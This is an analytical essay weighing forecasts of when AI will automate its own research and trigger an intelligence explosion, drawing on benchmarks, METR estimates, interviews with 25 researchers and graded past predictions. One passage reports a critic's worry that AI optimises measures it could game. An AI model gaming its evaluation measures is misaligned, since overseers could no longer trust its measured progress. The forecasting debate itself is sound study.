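Clark relied mainly on public evidence. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 per cent in sixteen months. Clark concluded that AI could already automate much of the engineering in AI development, and perhaps all of it. Since he thinks the field advances mostly through engineering, he expects that even an uncreative AI could advance its own development, though more slowly than a creative one.

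Clark gave 2027 only a 30 per cent chance because he thought research also needs some unconventional ideas, which AI had not yet produced in a major way. There was little evidence of such ideas at the time. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini system on around 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, of which they found one interesting. Five months later Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm, which weakens Clark's reason for doubting 2027. Some doubt remains, because he also warned that mathematics and computer science might suit AI unusually well, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed at research that had no fixed scoring rule.

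Clark thinks that if no AI has built its successor by the end of 2028, this will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", which human invention would have to fix. That conclusion is too strong, because a shortage of chips, a government pause or a company's reluctance to let an AI run its most expensive project could also prevent it. Clark notes that frontier models cost far more than small ones and take a lot of human work, and he expects a demonstration on a smaller model first. If agents had built better small models without human help by then, cost or caution would be a more likely explanation than a fundamental deficiency.

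### Whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like management

Patel used to expect a longer wait. In 2025 he gave a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast, and early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours.

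Patel accepts Ord's observation that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields of mathematics. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake. His example is the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Researchers had identified its main component, attention, before then, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that persistently combined known ideas might have done so.

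One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that an AI can only improve its score on a measure somebody has defined, and that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures an AI cannot game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that the first stage of training already has a good measure, the model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Patel suggests others, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

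Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and machine-written text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects. This is a reasonable answer to Wu's doubt for the first stage of training, but it is less convincing for the ability to run a research project over several months. Nobody has an equally good measure of that ability, and METR rates even recent models as only borderline at designing useful tests.

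Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are among those who disagree with Patel. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Patel would not deny that the chasm exists, but they dispute his view that most AI research falls on the checkable side. Their disagreement is therefore about the premises on ideas and evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat shadow evaluations with newer models, and the results could support either side.

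### How far the software loop would run

Erdil told Patel that he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in a software-only explosion, in which better AIs use a fixed stock of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might fit into six months. He thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify a probability above 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up a lot once AI does all the research. He also expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly.

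The disagreement is about the returns to research, and estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion, so neither position is unreasonable. By Erdil's figures, the explosion has about a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next two years, yet his median for full automation is fourteen years away. These forecasts are consistent if a software loop could bring automation early, but automation would otherwise have to wait for more chips and more real-world data.

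Erdil has long stressed chips and data. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, he said that automating research effort would not by itself "drive this enormous capabilities progress". He also said AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. That second claim soon looked wrong, since within months Claude Opus 4.6 was completing about half of METR's twelve-hour software tasks. His argument about chips and data has not been tested in a comparable way. His forecast dates have also changed. When he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching their company Mechanize, an interview with Patel opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades".

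Lifland and colleagues get dates in or near 2027 from several calculations. The simplest assumes that AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, and gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's ratings of how automated its work is gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. None of these three calculations allows for AI speeding up its own progress further. A fuller model does, and its median is February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate.

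Much of the data behind these methods comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The fuller model also depends on an estimate that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Lifland and colleagues derived that figure from METR's overall estimate and its guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI caused only 44 per cent, as Tadepalli's objection implies, the figure falls to about 1.4 and the model would presumably give a later date.

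### If the loop runs but society does not keep up

Kapoor and colleagues give no date for any of the three events. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations set. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. The benefits therefore depend on whether people can find faster ways to test drugs.

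This could be right even if Clark is also right. A model could train its successor in 2028 while hospitals, courts and most employers worked much as before. The argument is about how much an intelligence explosion would change and how soon, and only indirectly about whether AI can design its own successors.

### What 25 researchers said in 2025

Forecasts by well-known individuals may not represent the field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025, after inviting 182 people. They found seven through a search for papers on the subject, eight through workshops at leading conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at them,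 nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. But participants could call it a severe risk without expecting it to happen. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, including at least 11 of the 20 who had named the risk. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

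Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. This disagreement again concerns the premise about ideas. Fifteen of the 25 similarly distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out. Two thought the harder part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

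Participants also offered explanations for the divide. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and that talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like "a bit of a crackpot". Strong believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress. First-hand experience and self-selection would each produce this divide, and the interviews are not enough to separate their effects.

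The sample is too small and too unusual to show what AI researchers in general believe. Many participants already worked on the subject, 157 invited people did not take part, and people worried about the subject may have been more willing to talk. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

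### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over about eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting world politics, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd included his own forecasts, including one for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

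| Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | Tasks of 3 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
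| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones in about 2054 | September 2026 |

These misses are less independent than they appear in the table. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that many of his forecasts were too low because he did not know whether the faster trend would last. One mistake could therefore have caused several of the misses. Most of the measures are also the kind on which AI has improved fastest. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

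A different selection of forecasts makes AI look overhyped. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public forecasts. By September 2026, only one of the five predictions it had settled was correct. The failures include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by then. AI reached that share of Anthropic's own code in September 2026. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

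The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of its creators calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75. At 65 per cent, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own forecast, but an outside check by MIT Technology Review was also fairly favourable. It found the scenario largely right about revenue, data-centre spending, programming and hacking, and much less accurate about social, economic and regulatory change, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

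That pattern supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of how slowly institutions change. It does not yet support the scenario's boldest claim, that automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year, because that part of the scenario is still in the future. A forecaster can be right about two years of rising revenue and benchmark scores and still be wrong about what happens when AI takes over the research.

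The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, partly because the time horizon METR measures was doubling faster than he had thought and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier and admitted that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, which is a weakness in the method.

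METR's estimate came less than three months later. Even in the most aggressive version of the project's model, the probability that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November had been below 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and have not settled on an explanation. An outcome with such a low modelled probability is a good reason to expect faster progress than before, but it is also a reason to distrust the same model's new median of February 2027.

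### Who gains from an early date

Clark's employer sells the technology he is forecasting, and gains if investors and customers believe its models will soon do research by themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which covered his forecast and a new research programme at Anthropic in the same week, calls the announcement "a positioning play" as well as a warning. Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that a financial bubble inflates talk of superintelligence, and that such talk distracts people from the power a few companies already hold.

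El Louadi's technical case is weaker now than when he made it in November 2025. He wrote that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR has since measured an acceleration. He also pointed to shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but gains on any test have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. He is still right that nobody has shown a system improving itself openly and without human help over many rounds.

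People outside the companies have interests too. The AI Futures Project is calling for a pause, which seems more urgent if the danger is a year away. Kapoor and colleagues set out their view while announcing a research organisation based on it. Erdil's forecast is hard to explain by his employment, because he works at Google DeepMind, and Mechanize aimed to automate all work, yet his dates are among the latest.

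Motives matter less when readers can check the evidence. They can look up most of the benchmarks in Clark's essay. Lifland and colleagues' case for 2027 depends most on METR's assessment, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind that assessment.
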